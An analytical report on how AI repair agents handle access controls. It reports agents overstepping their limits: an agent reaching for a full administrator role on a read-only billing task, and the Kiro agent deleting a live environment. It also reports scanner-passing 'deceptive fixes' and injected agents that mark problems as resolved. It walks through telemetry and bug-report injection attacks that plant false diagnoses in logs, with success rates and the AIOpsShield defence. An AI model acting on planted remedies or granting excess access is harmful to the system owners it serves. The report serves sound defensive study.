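This restriction is awkward for a repair agent, which can add a missing permission to a service's role only if it has that permission itself or has `escalate`. An agent that serves many teams therefore needs either the combined permissions of all their services or `escalate`, which removes any limit on what it can add. `bind` is a better compromise because an administrator can restrict it to named roles. In the documentation's example, a user can attach only `admin`, `edit` and `view`, and only in one namespace. An administrator could define a short list of much narrower roles for a repair agent to attach.

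The restriction also leaves other routes to escalation open. An agent with broad rights can still grant all of them to the invoice service. An agent with `edit` can start a pod under an account with more permissions without changing a role. If the agent works through a pipeline, Kubernetes checks the permissions of the pipeline's account, which makes the request, so a pipeline with administrator rights passes the check regardless of the agent's own permissions.

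### AWS permissions boundaries

A permissions boundary sets the maximum rights that a user or role can get from its own policies, but grants no rights itself. If *I* is what those policies allow and *B* is what the boundary allows, the resulting rights are *I* ∩ *B*, minus anything a deny rule forbids.

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* illustrates this with María, an administrator who delegates the creation of users to Zhang. Zhang can create a user only if he attaches a particular boundary. He forgets at first, and AWS refuses the request. He then attaches the boundary and gives the new user, Nikhil, a policy with full access to IAM, but the boundary still prevents Nikhil from creating users or editing his own policies. María also forbids Zhang to edit the boundary policies or remove anyone's boundary, because otherwise he could undo the limit.

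For the invoice service, the team could attach a boundary that allows only reading from `orders-eu` and `orders-all`. If the agent then writes the all-buckets rule, the job runs and the re-test passes, but the role still can't delete anything or read `payroll`, even if nobody notices the bad rule. The boundary doesn't help if the bucket name was a typing error, because the service can now read `orders-all` without needing to.

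Boundaries also have gaps. Zhang's boundary gives him no access to storage, but he can create a user who has it, and AWS says that María is in effect trusting him with storage too. He can also create access keys for that user, so his effective rights include storage. The Kubernetes restriction would have stopped him from giving the user storage access, because he lacks that access himself.

Rules attached to a resource can also grant access that a boundary doesn't allow. Nikhil's boundary does not mention the service that stores secrets, but he can still read a secret if the rule attached to it allows him to. For a role such as the invoice service's, the boundary limits a rule that names the role but not one that names the role's current session. An explicit deny in the boundary blocks access in all these cases. This matters for repair agents because AWS's ready-made policy for its DevOps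 Agent lets the agent change a bucket's access rules if an operator approves.

A boundary on the invoice role also does little good if the pipeline can remove that boundary, so the team would have to limit the pipeline's role as well.

### Limits on editing pipelines

GitHub stores pipeline definitions in the folder `.github/workflows/` and requires a separate permission to change them. In *Control permissions does not allow adding workflow files* (stefanbuck), a forum user gives a token write access to a repository's contents and finds that GitHub still rejects a push containing a workflow file. In *GitHub OAuth scope issue preventing writes to workflow files in Zapier integration*, another user describes an automated fixer meant to update version numbers in pipeline files. It could write everywhere else in the repository, but in that folder it got only a "404 Not Found" error. That message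 makes the problem hard for an agent to diagnose, and fixing it requires a token with more permissions.

A limit on changing pipeline files has to cover every way of introducing such a change. GitHub (2023) extended its limit to software releases, so that in certain cases an app needs the workflow permission to create a release from a commit that modifies a pipeline file.

However, protecting the definition doesn't protect the files it uses. A definition may only tell the pipeline to run a script or apply everything in a folder, so an agent that can edit that script or folder controls what the pipeline does. In the invoice example, the agent never edits the pipeline's definition, so this limit would not stop it.

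GitHub therefore also restricts when its coding agent, Copilot, can trigger a pipeline. Copilot can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge its own changes. By default, GitHub doesn't run workflows on those changes until a user with write access clicks an approval button. Waiting for approval slows testing, so in March 2026 GitHub added a setting that skips it. Only a repository administrator can change the setting, and GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or access to its secrets.

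If the invoice team used these defaults, a person would have to approve or merge the agent's permission file before the pipeline applied it. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in `.github/workflows/`, but the dangerous file here would be in `invoices/`.

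## Do agents weaken access controls when nobody is attacking them?

Agents sometimes do, or try to, but the evidence is weaker than some of the published percentages suggest. Three experiments from 2026 tested how language models handle access rules when no attacker is present. The tasks were tightening a rule that was too loose, writing a rule from an English sentence, and fixing a vulnerability in a web application. None of the experiments gave an agent an "access denied" error and the freedom to edit permissions, which is the invoice service's situation. Accounts of deployed agents are more directly relevant, but each describes a single case.

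The repair agent in the invoice example could cause trouble in three ways. It could write a weak policy, such as the all-buckets rule. It could exceed its task, say by rewriting the service's retry logic when asked only to fix the bucket name. Or it could do damage with permissions it already has, for example by deleting the service to rebuild it. A weak policy always affects access control, an unrequested action does so only if it changes permissions, and deleting the service changes nobody's permissions.

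A study of repairs also has to compare what the policy allows before and after the repair. The repair has widened access only if the new policy allows a request that the old one did not. A repair that leaves a dangerous rule in place has failed, but it hasn't given anyone new rights.

### Terraform repairs that satisfy the scanner

Terraform is a widely used tool for describing cloud infrastructure in text files. Many teams check those files with a scanner such as Checkov, which reports each violation of its security rules as a finding. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) gave such findings to language models and asked for repairs. In the relevant cases, the fault was too much access, so the model had to restrict access rather than expand it as the invoice agent does.

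The experiment used 96 Terraform modules, which are sets of files describing related resources. The researchers planted one defect in each of 28 modules, and the other 68 came from public GitHub repositories. Three models each attempted every module once. The researchers gave them the file and the finding in a prompt, and asked for a minimal patch that addressed only that finding. The prompt did not explain what the security rule was meant to achieve.

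The researchers then ran five checks on each repair:

1. Is the reported finding gone?
2. Does the scanner report any other finding?
3. Is the file valid Terraform?
4. Can Terraform produce a plan, which is a list of the changes it would make to the live cloud?
5. Can that plan be compared with the plan for the original file?

They never applied a plan. If a comparison was possible, human annotators judged whether the repair had solved the underlying problem.

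| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported finding gone | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| No findings of any kind | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Terraform could produce a plan | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| Real-world repairs that people judged | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Finding gone but problem still there | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The second row looks worse than it is because the prompt told the models to leave unrelated problems alone. A file that started with five findings should still have had four.

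The last row is the most important. It shows what Alsaid and colleagues call *deceptive fixes*, in which the finding disappears, the file is valid and the plan works, but the security problem remains. Despite the name, the study found no evidence that any model set out to evade the scanner. The models did far better on the planted defects, where annotators judged 23 repairs per model and found no deceptive fixes.

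Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes involved wildcards in access policies. In one case, a policy allowed every storage operation on every resource. Gemini split the rule into one that named specific resources and another that kept the wildcard in a place where, according to the paper, the scanner did not flag it. The broad rule still applied, so the narrow one did not reduce access.

The scanner missed the surplus access, as the invoice agent's re-test had. The rule meant to catch it matched a particular arrangement of text, and the models could rearrange the text without changing who had access to what.

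### As bad as before, or worse?

Alsaid and colleagues write that each deceptive fix left permissions "unchanged or worse", but their case-by-case breakdown for Gemini includes none that got worse. In eight cases, the wildcard permissions stayed the same. In another, the policy became narrower, going from allowing every action on AWS's permission system to allowing only reads, though still for every resource. In the tenth, a placeholder credential remained accessible.

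The paper defines a deceptive fix as one where some security property was unsafe before the repair and is still unsafe after it. Under this definition, a model that turned read access into full control would get the same label as one that changed nothing.

Nine of the ten repairs triggered a scanner finding that the original file had not, compared with 10 of 23 successful repairs to planted defects. This is the one hint that something got worse, but a new finding does not necessarily mean wider access. The scanner has many rules, and rearranging a policy can cause a wildcard that was already there to trigger a different rule.

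So the ten cases are evidence that a model can fail to tighten access while appearing to succeed, but not that it loosened access. A false repair can still be worse than no repair, because closing the finding removes a reason for somebody to look at the policy. It's unclear how much this matters here, since most of the repairs produced a new finding that might have drawn attention to the same file.

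The annotators also worked out the permissions by reading the policies, without checking in AWS what the policies would allow. Reading is probably good enough to spot a remaining wildcard, but it is less reliable for policies whose effect depends on conditions or on deny rules elsewhere in the account.

### How far to trust the 71%

*TerraProbe* prominently reports 10 deceptive fixes out of 14 (71.4%), but this percentage is not the chance that a model's Terraform repair is deceptive.

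The 14 cases are what remained of 68 after most of the real-world modules failed to produce a usable plan. Many failed for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as dependencies that the test environment could not fetch. When the researchers added scaffolding to get around this, 45 modules reached the comparison. The 31 additional cases included 28 good repairs, three that failed to remove the finding, and no deceptive fixes. Across both groups, 10 of 45 repairs were deceptive, or 22%, compared with 71% of the original 14. Alsaid and colleagues treat the scaffolded results only as a check on how sensitive the experiment is to its environment, which is fair, but the gap between the two rates suggests that this sensitivity is considerable.

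Nine of the ten cases also depend on a single scanner rule, which the paper seems to have misidentified. The paper describes CKV2_AWS_11 as a rule that flags wildcard resources in access policies. In Checkov's index, CKV2_AWS_11 checks whether a virtual network keeps logs of its traffic, and the wildcard check is listed under CKV_AWS_355 and CKV_AWS_356.

This may be a clerical error that leaves the findings intact, or the models may have added the wildcards during the repairs. Switching on traffic logging often requires creating a role that can write the logs, and a model could easily give that role a wildcard. In that case, the repairs would have widened access after all, which would also explain why nearly all of them triggered a new finding. The paper's case list contradicts this reading, since it describes wildcards that were there before the repair. Anyone with the stored model outputs,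 which the researchers say they have released, could settle this by comparing the files.

Some of the smaller figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 80.0% of GPT-4o's nine deceptive fixes and 85.7% of Claude's eight introduced a new finding, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of fixes.

The study finds no statistically significant difference between the three models' rates and concludes that the problem is systemic. With only 14 cases per model, the test could reliably detect only a very large difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 88% for Gemini and from 33% to 78% for Claude. All three models are well behind current ones, and each had a single attempt with no feedback.

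Given these limitations, the results show only that capable models, asked in good faith to remove a dangerous permission, can produce a patch that passes every automated check and leaves the permission in place. How often this happens is unknown. Alsaid and colleagues suggest that stating the purpose of the rule in the prompt might make it less frequent, but they leave that experiment to future work.

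### Rules written from plain English

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) tested roughly whether a model gets a rule right when the rule's purpose is written down. They had a model translate 372 English statements about who may do what into Rego, the policy language of Open Policy Agent, a program that other software can consult before allowing a request.

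In the baseline condition, the model received one statement and a short prompt to write valid Rego that denies access by default and preserves the statement's meaning as closely as possible. A translation counted as correct only if it compiled, passed a style checker, allowed a request it should allow and denied one it should deny. The model correctly translated 15.3% of the statements in this condition.

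That doesn't mean the other 84.7% were dangerous. A policy could fail because of its style, or because the model returned no code at all, and a missing policy gives nobody access. The results for particular kinds of statement are more informative:

| Kind of statement | Baseline wrong | With the structured pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids something | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Depends on who owns the resource | 60% | 0% |
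| Depends on the resource's or person's status | 44.4% | 0% |

The 62.5% needs some explanation. Take the statement "Nurses are not allowed to change prescriptions". A faithful translation would include an active rule along these lines:

```
deny if {
  input.subject.role == "nurse"
  input.action == "change"
  input.resource == "prescription"
}
```

The baseline often wrote only this instead:

```
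default allow := false
```

On its own, the second version also stops nurses from changing prescriptions, because it stops everyone from doing anything. If someone then adds a rule that lets clinical staff edit patient records, nurses still can't change prescriptions as long as the policy has an active deny rule and the system gives it priority. Without a deny rule, nurses can change them, and nothing in the policy shows that this was ever prohibited.

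As with the invoice service, a later agent that finds only the default can't tell that somebody specifically wanted to keep nurses out, and it may add the missing permission in good faith. A badly written deny rule can therefore lead to an over-grant later, even if it gives nobody extra access at first.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe models that make errors with ownership and status. The models drop phrases such as "for their team", or translate "the assigned nurse" into a rule that admits any nurse. In a hospital with 200 nurses, the second mistake opens a patient's record to 199 people who should not see it. The code still compiles, and a test that only checks whether the assigned nurse gets in will pass.

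These percentages probably come from small groups. They are consistent with as few as eight prohibitions, five ownership rules and nine status rules, so a couple of different outcomes could have changed them substantially.

The pipeline that did better first splits each statement into its parts (the decision, the person, the action, the resource, any condition and the purpose) and checks them against a list of names that the organisation uses. It then writes the code, tests it and repairs it. It got 50.3% of all statements right. One in eight prohibitions still came out wrong by the paper's own figures, although Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy write in one place that the pipeline reduced the security failures to zero. The pipeline also generates tests and sometimes repairs them, so code that passes may not fully match the English statement, as they acknowledge.

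This experiment shows that a model translating an owner's intention into an access rule in one go can lose the part that restricts access, even when the intention is stated in a single sentence. A repair agent could make the same mistake. If it asks the owner of the order data what the invoice service may read and gets a clear answer, it still has to write the rule correctly. The experiment didn't test repairs, however. It had no broken service and no earlier policy, so it can't show that models widen access under pressure to clear an error.

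### Closing holes in web applications

A third experiment tested newer models and included full agents. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, collected 46 real flaws from six open-source applications, including a medical records system and a cloud storage platform. Each flaw let someone do something the application should have refused, such as reading another user's data.

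The study defines the flaws in a way that is useful beyond web applications. Every application has an intended policy, whether or not anyone wrote it down, and its code implements a policy that may differ. For a request *q*, write *P*(*q*) for the intended decision and *P*<sub>impl</sub>(*q*) for what the code does. Two sets then describe everything that can be wrong:

*Vuln* = { *q* : *P*(*q*) = deny and *P*<sub>impl</sub>(*q*) = allow }

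*Over* = { *q* : *P*(*q*) = allow and *P*<sub>impl</sub>(*q*) = deny }

*Vuln* is the set of requests that the code wrongly allows, and *Over* is the set it wrongly refuses. The invoice service's failed job belongs in *Over* if the team meant to switch buckets. The all-buckets rule would remove that job from *Over* but add many requests to *Vuln*.

A patch counts as effective if it blocks the reported exploit and still allows every legitimate request that worked before. For flaws that leak data, the researchers put a unique marker in a victim's record, ran the attack and looked for the marker in the response. For flaws that let an attacker change data, they inspected the database after the attack. They also checked that a user with proper access could still do the same thing.

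This test is better than the one in the usual repair loop because it includes a request that must fail as well as one that must succeed. But it doesn't check that the patch adds nothing to *Vuln*, so a patch could fix the reported vulnerability, introduce another and still count as effective.

Agents probably rarely widen access in practice when they repair a flaw that grants too much of it. Liu and colleagues observe that such repairs mostly involve adding an authorisation check. An added check can refuse requests that used to succeed, but it normally can't allow ones that used to fail. Adding an allow rule to a cloud policy, by contrast, can only widen access. An agent that repairs excess access therefore tends to err by leaving a hole open or locking people out, while one that repairs missing access tends to err by letting too many people in, so good results on the first task don't carry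 over to the second.

Each system had three attempts to fix each flaw, without network access so that it could not look up the official patch. The agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, produced an effective patch in 79.0% of its attempts, and the agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, did so in 76.8%. Eight models that had to answer in a single turn averaged 37.7%.

Much of that difference had little to do with security. More than a third of the single-turn patches were so badly formatted that the patching tool rejected them. When the researchers returned the tool's error messages to the model and let it try again, and then also let it browse the repository, the averages changed as follows:

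| Setting | Patch could be applied | Exploit blocked | Normal use still worked | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 62.5% | 42.8% | 49.5% | 37.7% |
| With error messages from the patching tool | 96.1% | 56.9% | 77.5% | 51.2% |
| With repository browsing as well | 93.4% | 72.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% |

In the middle row, nearly every patch could now be applied, but about four in ten of those still failed the exploit test. Letting the model read other files reduced that share to a little over two in ten.

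An example from XWiki, a wiki program, shows why reading more files helped. To fix a flaw involving accounts that an administrator had disabled, Kimi K2.7-Code wrote a patch that checked whether the account's `disabled` property was set. XWiki has no such property. It uses one called `active`, which is zero for a disabled account, so the new check had no effect. The model had not received the file that defines this property. The patch looks sensible, so a reviewer who doesn't know XWiki could easily approve it.

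Human administrators in Shen's logging experiment did much better when the error message contained the information they needed, and models seem to benefit from feedback in a similar way. Opus 4.8 went from 30.4% with a single answer to 75.4% with feedback and browsing, and reached 79.0% in Claude Code. The *TerraProbe* and Rego baseline figures both come from single attempts without feedback, so they may not reflect what agents do.

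A failed patch in this benchmark either left the exploit working, with access no wider than before, or took access away from legitimate users. Liu and colleagues mention that some patches stop the attack by refusing everybody. The benchmark does not test what happens after such a patch, when an automated loop might receive a complaint about too little access and begin the kind of repair that tends to grant too much.

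The models also did better than the humans in some cases. A model's patch for a flaw in Apache InLong, a data integration program, happened to close a second access-control flaw that had gone unnoticed for more than three years. The researchers reported the second flaw to the maintainers. So a bug-fixing agent can also strengthen access controls without being asked.

This benchmark is the most encouraging of the three pieces of evidence on whether a capable model would apply least privilege anyway. Current agents can usually work out an unwritten access policy from the surrounding code and enforce it. However, every task described the flaw and the steps to exploit it, so the agents knew that the problem was too much access. An agent that starts from a failed nightly job would not have that information.

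### What deployed agents have done

In August 2026, Anthropic described a case much closer to the invoice example. Claude's task was to set up read-only access to billing information, but it tried to use a role with full administrative control. A permission classifier stopped it.

No error prompted this grant, so it wasn't strictly an automated fix. But the excess is unusually easy to measure, because the request said the job required only reading billing data. The role included every right an administrator has, so almost all of the grant was unnecessary. Because the request stated what was needed, missing information can't be the whole explanation, as it might be for an agent that sees only "permission denied".

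One case can't establish why a model would do this. The broad grant may have been quicker, as a wildcard often is, because an administrator role is ready-made and certain to include billing access.

The case also falls under two of the three kinds of trouble, because granting the role would have exceeded the task and produced a weak policy. Often only one of these happens. The agent in Anthropic's earlier example, which searched configuration files for other credentials after an authentication error, exceeded its task without changing any policy. It was trying to use more access, but nobody's recorded permissions would have grown if it had succeeded.

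A better-known incident involves Kiro, an Amazon coding agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers had let Kiro change a live system in December 2025. The agent reportedly had the same rights as a human operator. It responded to a small bug by deleting the environment to rebuild it, which caused an outage.

Amazon instead attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls that gave the role involved broader permissions than the engineer's colleagues expected. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, and that the interruption affected a single service in one region.

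The two accounts differ mainly over blame. A person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, so the permissions were a cause. But an experienced engineer would probably not have deleted a live environment because of a small bug, so the agent's judgement was also a cause. Amazon has an interest in defending its product, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

Neither account describes the agent escalating privileges or weakening access controls. Kiro used rights it already had, and nobody had more access afterwards than before. If Amazon is right, people had made access control weak before the agent started. The incident is often cited as an example of AI agents out of control, and it is a strong argument for giving agents fewer rights.

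Sorted by what happened to access, the findings look like this:

| Finding | Kind of trouble | Did access become wider? |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcards that survived repair, in Alsaid and colleagues | Weak policy left in place | Not in the ten cases listed |
| Lost prohibitions and conditions, in Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | Weak policy newly written | There was no earlier policy, but some rules allowed more than the statement did |
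| Failed patches, in Liu and colleagues | Weak check left in place, or legitimate users locked out | The tests did not look for newly opened access |
| Administrator role for a billing task | Weak policy and exceeding the task | It would have, if the classifier had not stopped it |
| Kiro outage | Damage with rights already held | No |

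## How can an outsider steer an agent's fix?

In the cases so far, agents made mistakes on their own, but an outsider can also cause one by planting a false explanation of a fault in the records that the agent reads.

### A stranger's words in an error log

Programs log errors so that somebody can find the cause later. Because the cause often involves what a user typed, the log usually includes the username from a failed login and the requested address when a page is missing. Anyone who can use the public side of a service can therefore write a little text into its private logs, without an account at the company or any way to edit the logs directly.

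Suppose the invoice service logs the customer's company name whenever it can't process an order. A customer could use the name field to blame the failure on missing storage rights and recommend granting them. When the order fails, an alert fires, and the repair agent reads the customer's recommendation in a log line written by the company's own software.

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) calls this *telemetry injection*. (AIOps is the industry's name for using AI in IT operations.) Security engineers have long dealt with a related problem, log injection, in which an attacker breaks a log's format to forge entries or hide traces. Telemetry injection leaves the format intact, so format checks don't stop it. It works only if the system has a public interface, an agent that investigates faults, and at least one record that includes text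 an outsider typed. Some agents start work when errors pile up, so an outsider may also be able to influence when the agent investigates.

### A diagnosis rather than a command

The best-known kind of injected text is an explicit command to ignore all previous instructions and do something else. Such a command conflicts with the task the operator gave the agent, and developers train their models to resist it.

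A false diagnosis doesn't conflict with the agent's task, because the agent is already looking for a cause and a remedy. The diagnosis offers a plausible cause for the error and a remedy that would make sense if that cause were real. An agent that accepts them finishes early and reports the incident as solved.

Pasquini and colleagues call this *adversarial reward-hacking*. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that earns a good score without achieving what its designers wanted, much as the all-buckets rule passes the re-test. Here the outsider plants the shortcut. The re-test is probably even less useful than before, because if the outsider caused the errors, they end when the outsider stops causing them, whatever the agent changed.

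### 180 trials on three applications

Pasquini and colleagues tested the idea on AIOpsLab, a set of realistic practice systems for operations agents. They used all three of its applications: SocialNet, AstronomyShop and HotelReservation. Each agent had at most 35 steps, in which it could read logs, metrics and traces, run shell commands and submit a solution.

They tried two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Flash adds supervision of the workflow and a way to use past failures. Each design ran on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1. The outsider knew nothing about the agent or the inside of the system, and wanted one of three harmful remedies:

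- adding a package source that the outsider controls, from which the machine would then install software
- downgrading a service to a version with a known vulnerability
- weakening a security setting, for example by switching health checks from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one

The researchers ran each of these 36 combinations five times on freshly installed machines, for 180 trials. The agent ended up with the outsider's remedy in 90% of them.

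| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet 97%, AstronomyShop 92%, HotelReservation 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful remedy | Downgrade 93%, package source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

Whether an outsider could steer the fix depended most on the application, for reasons that had little to do with the agents' judgement. In HotelReservation, outsiders could add text to the records only as part of a web address, and URL encoding garbled it. AstronomyShop produces a lot of telemetry that outsiders can't influence, so an agent sometimes finished without reading a planted entry.

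The 12-point gap between the models amounts to about ten trials out of 90. Pasquini and colleagues think GPT-4.1 was better at noticing that the planted entries looked broken and contained advice that didn't belong there. It still accepted most of them, even in the more careful Flash design, where the attack succeeded 82.2% of the time. The researchers also think the downgrade had a higher success rate because it most resembles a normal repair. This is plausible, but the difference from the other two remedies is only three trials out of 60.

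In a smaller experiment without the alert, the agent ran on a schedule and had to look for problems by itself. The experiment used the combination of design and model that had been hardest to attack, and the agent adopted the planted remedy in 11 of 15 runs.

The agents often added true details to the false diagnosis. In one run, the planted text blamed the web server, and the agent looked up the server's exact version and included it in its report. A person deciding whether to approve the fix would then see a specific, partly correct explanation, with no sign that its central claim came from an outsider. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show how many would have noticed the false claim.

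### The same attack with ordinary commands

To find out whether the false diagnosis was responsible for these results, the researchers replaced it with ten standard injection phrases collected from the internet, followed by the same harmful remedy. They tried each phrase three times on SocialNet with ReAct and GPT-4o, the easiest setting for the attacker. None succeeded. In 53.6% of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious, and sometimes it proposed countermeasures. In 42.9% it ignored the text, and in the remaining 3.6% it ran out of steps. (These percentages fit 28 runs rather than 30.)

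The experiment changed two things at once. The false diagnosis was an explanation tailored to the application and the incident, whereas the standard phrases were commands, and most of them had nothing to do with servers, such as a request for help with a novel or a complaint about a late order. A command tailored to the incident might have had a success rate above zero. The data support only the conclusion that Pasquini and colleagues draw, which is that an untailored text is very unlikely to work.

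Software that looks for injected text didn't help much either. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean records. They look for text that resembles an attempt to take over a model, but the false diagnoses resemble troubleshooting advice. The detectors also examined each line separately, while a planted line is odd mainly because of its context, since a username shouldn't contain instructions for a web server.

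### What the 90% leaves open

An attack counted as a success if the agent submitted the remedy the outsider wanted. This is a reasonable measure for an agent that applies its own fixes. If a person or another program has to approve the fix first, the damage would presumably be lower, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the remedies matched. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes, and comparing two remedies isn't difficult, but 20 correct judgements are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, because it analyses 20 failed trials while a 90% success rate implies 18. Neither problem is large enough to change the finding that the attack usually succeeds.

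The test conditions probably favoured the attacker. The applications had no real fault, so the agent had no evidence of a true cause to weigh against the planted explanation. In a real outage, it would also find evidence of the actual cause. The tests used two old models, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and one of GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

All three remedies are privilege escalation, because they give a stranger access that the owner never meant to give, even though nobody grants a permission or edits a policy. The weakened setting comes closest to a grant, because it removes a protection for everyone. The package source arguably does more harm than a grant would, since the outsider's software would run with the rights of the machine that installs it.

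It's unclear whether agents would accept a planted permission grant as readily as a planted version downgrade. After an access error, a grant should look at least as natural as a downgrade, but a model may be more likely to reject a wildcard permission than a version number. A grant that looks modest, such as the right to change one bucket's access rules, might avoid that rejection.

### Hiding what outsiders wrote

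Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which hides everything in the telemetry that an outsider could have written, without checking whether it is malicious.

Before the agent goes into service, the defenders enter a harmless marker word into every public input they can find, then search the logs, metrics and traces for it. An outsider could insert text anywhere the marker appears. A language model writes a template for each kind of log line that contains the marker, separating the words the application always prints from the part a user filled in. AIOpsShield tests each template on lines filled with random characters and, if the template fails, has the model write another. More strictly structured records, such as traces, don't need a language model for this step. Outsiders can't influence the setup because it uses only the defenders' own test data.

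When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the text that came from users with neutral labels. If somebody entered a paragraph of repair advice as a username, the agent sees only that `User#12` failed to log in. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can tell whether one user caused forty errors or forty users caused one each. Human engineers can still read the original log.

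For the invoice service, a label would replace the customer's company name. The bucket name `orders-all` would stay visible because it comes from the team's own configuration, so the agent could still diagnose the original fault.

The researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. This is encouraging, but the test wasn't demanding. To find the fields that outsiders can fill, AIOpsShield uses the same software that the attack uses to reach them, so this attack was unlikely to find a field that the defence had missed. A different attacker might find one. Pasquini and colleagues reply that defenders have the advantage, because they can read the source code and add inputs that the software overlooked. Defenders would have to keep doing this, since a new release can add a log line that no template covers. Some records may also have too little structure for any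 template to fit.

Hiding text could make the agent worse at its job. To measure this, the researchers ran a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 on 12 repair tasks, three times each, with no attacker. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. However, all 12 tasks are variants of two faults, a wrong port number and a missing database user, and neither depends on anything a customer typed. In five of the tasks, the agent failed every time even without AIOpsShield, so those tasks couldn't show whether AIOpsShield made it perform worse.

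Other faults do depend on the user's text. If the invoice job crashes on every company name that contains an unusual character, the agent can see that `Company#7` fails every night but can't find out why. A label could perhaps include safe facts about the hidden text, such as its length or the kinds of characters in it, but the researchers didn't test this. An engineer can always look at the original log, but then the repair is no longer automatic.

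AIOpsShield also covers only telemetry, but text can reach the agent through other routes, such as a compromised tool. AIOpsShield has no effect when the agent grants too much access without an outsider's influence.

### Error trackers and bug reports

Some records come almost entirely from outside. Sentry, a widely used error tracker, collects crash reports from websites and apps. Because a website's reports come from visitors' browsers, the key for submitting them is in the site's public code. Sentry's documentation describes this as safe because the key can only be used to submit data, not to read it. That was reasonable while people read the reports, but a stranger can use the key to report a crash that never happened.

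Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, published on 9 June 2026, describes how coding agents responded to such reports. Tenet submitted false errors that included a supposed resolution. When a developer asked an agent to fix the error, the agent treated the resolution as Sentry's own guidance and ran the code it recommended. That code ran with the developer's rights, so an attacker could reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials. The outsider's effective rights now included whatever those credentials opened, again without anyone editing a policy.

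Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, puts the success rate at 85%. Tenet Security itself reports that more than 100 agents acted on planted errors in controlled testing, and that 2,388 organisations were exposed, though not necessarily attacked. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that the agents ran the code even when told to ignore such data, so a warning in the prompt is apparently a weak defence.

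Tenet has a commercial interest in these results. It sells protection against rogue agents and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), launched publicly on 17 June, eight days after the date on its report. Tenet argues that the attack can now be caught only where the agent runs, a conclusion that suits its business. The 85% is therefore best read as a vendor's own count. The basic finding is more credible than the exact rate because it agrees with what Pasquini's team found independently.

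Sentry's response is known mainly through Tenet. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet notified the company on 3 June and that Sentry added a filter for the specific text used in the demonstration. Such a filter stops little else. According to Callahan, Sentry also called the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry has a point, since a service that accepts crash reports from any browser cannot reliably distinguish an invented crash from a real one. An agent can't distinguish them either, as Tenet notes in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

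In August, Tenet demonstrated an attack that is more relevant to automated fixes because it changed live settings. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes how a firewall from the internet company Cloudflare blocked a malicious request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the log and changed the organisation's domain settings to point its web address to a server the attacker controlled. The agent then reported the issue as resolved. Tenet says the attack worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

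In another of these demonstrations, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read a false report and adopted the fix proposed in it. Seer passed the fix to a coding agent, which trusted it as Seer's own finding and ran the attacker's code. Hiding outsiders' text only from the coding agent would not have helped, because that agent received the fix from Seer.

Tenet says all these attacks are possible because the same AI reads outside data and can act on it. Taking away that AI's permission to make changes would address this directly.

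Bug reports that people write by hand raise the same problem, but AIOpsShield can't handle them because the outsider's text is the task, and an agent can't fix a bug if a label has replaced its description. Vaughan (2026) reports on IssueTrojanBench, a benchmark that Singh, Yang and Chen published in July 2026 to test coding agents with malicious bug reports. Across 4,176 runs with Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, 66.5% of the malicious texts got past every safeguard. The model's own refusal, rather than the software around it, stopped most of the attacks that failed. An agent's safety could therefore change considerably whenever its owner switches models.

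### Results for newer models

The most favourable result for current models comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, covering the versions of Claude Code and Codex publicly available on 17 July 2026. Anthropic reports, in a summary quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, that the evaluators used 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios it had not seen, and that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In this mode, Claude Code works without asking a person to approve each action.

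This result is far below 90%, probably in large part because of better models and safeguards. The test is also more convincing because the scenarios were withheld from Anthropic, so the company couldn't prepare for them. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and ten runs of one scenario provide much less information than ten different scenarios. If the 72 were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with about 4% of attacks working. Attackers also don't choose at random. Tenet used a second AI agent to rewrite its text after each refusal until the target accepted it.

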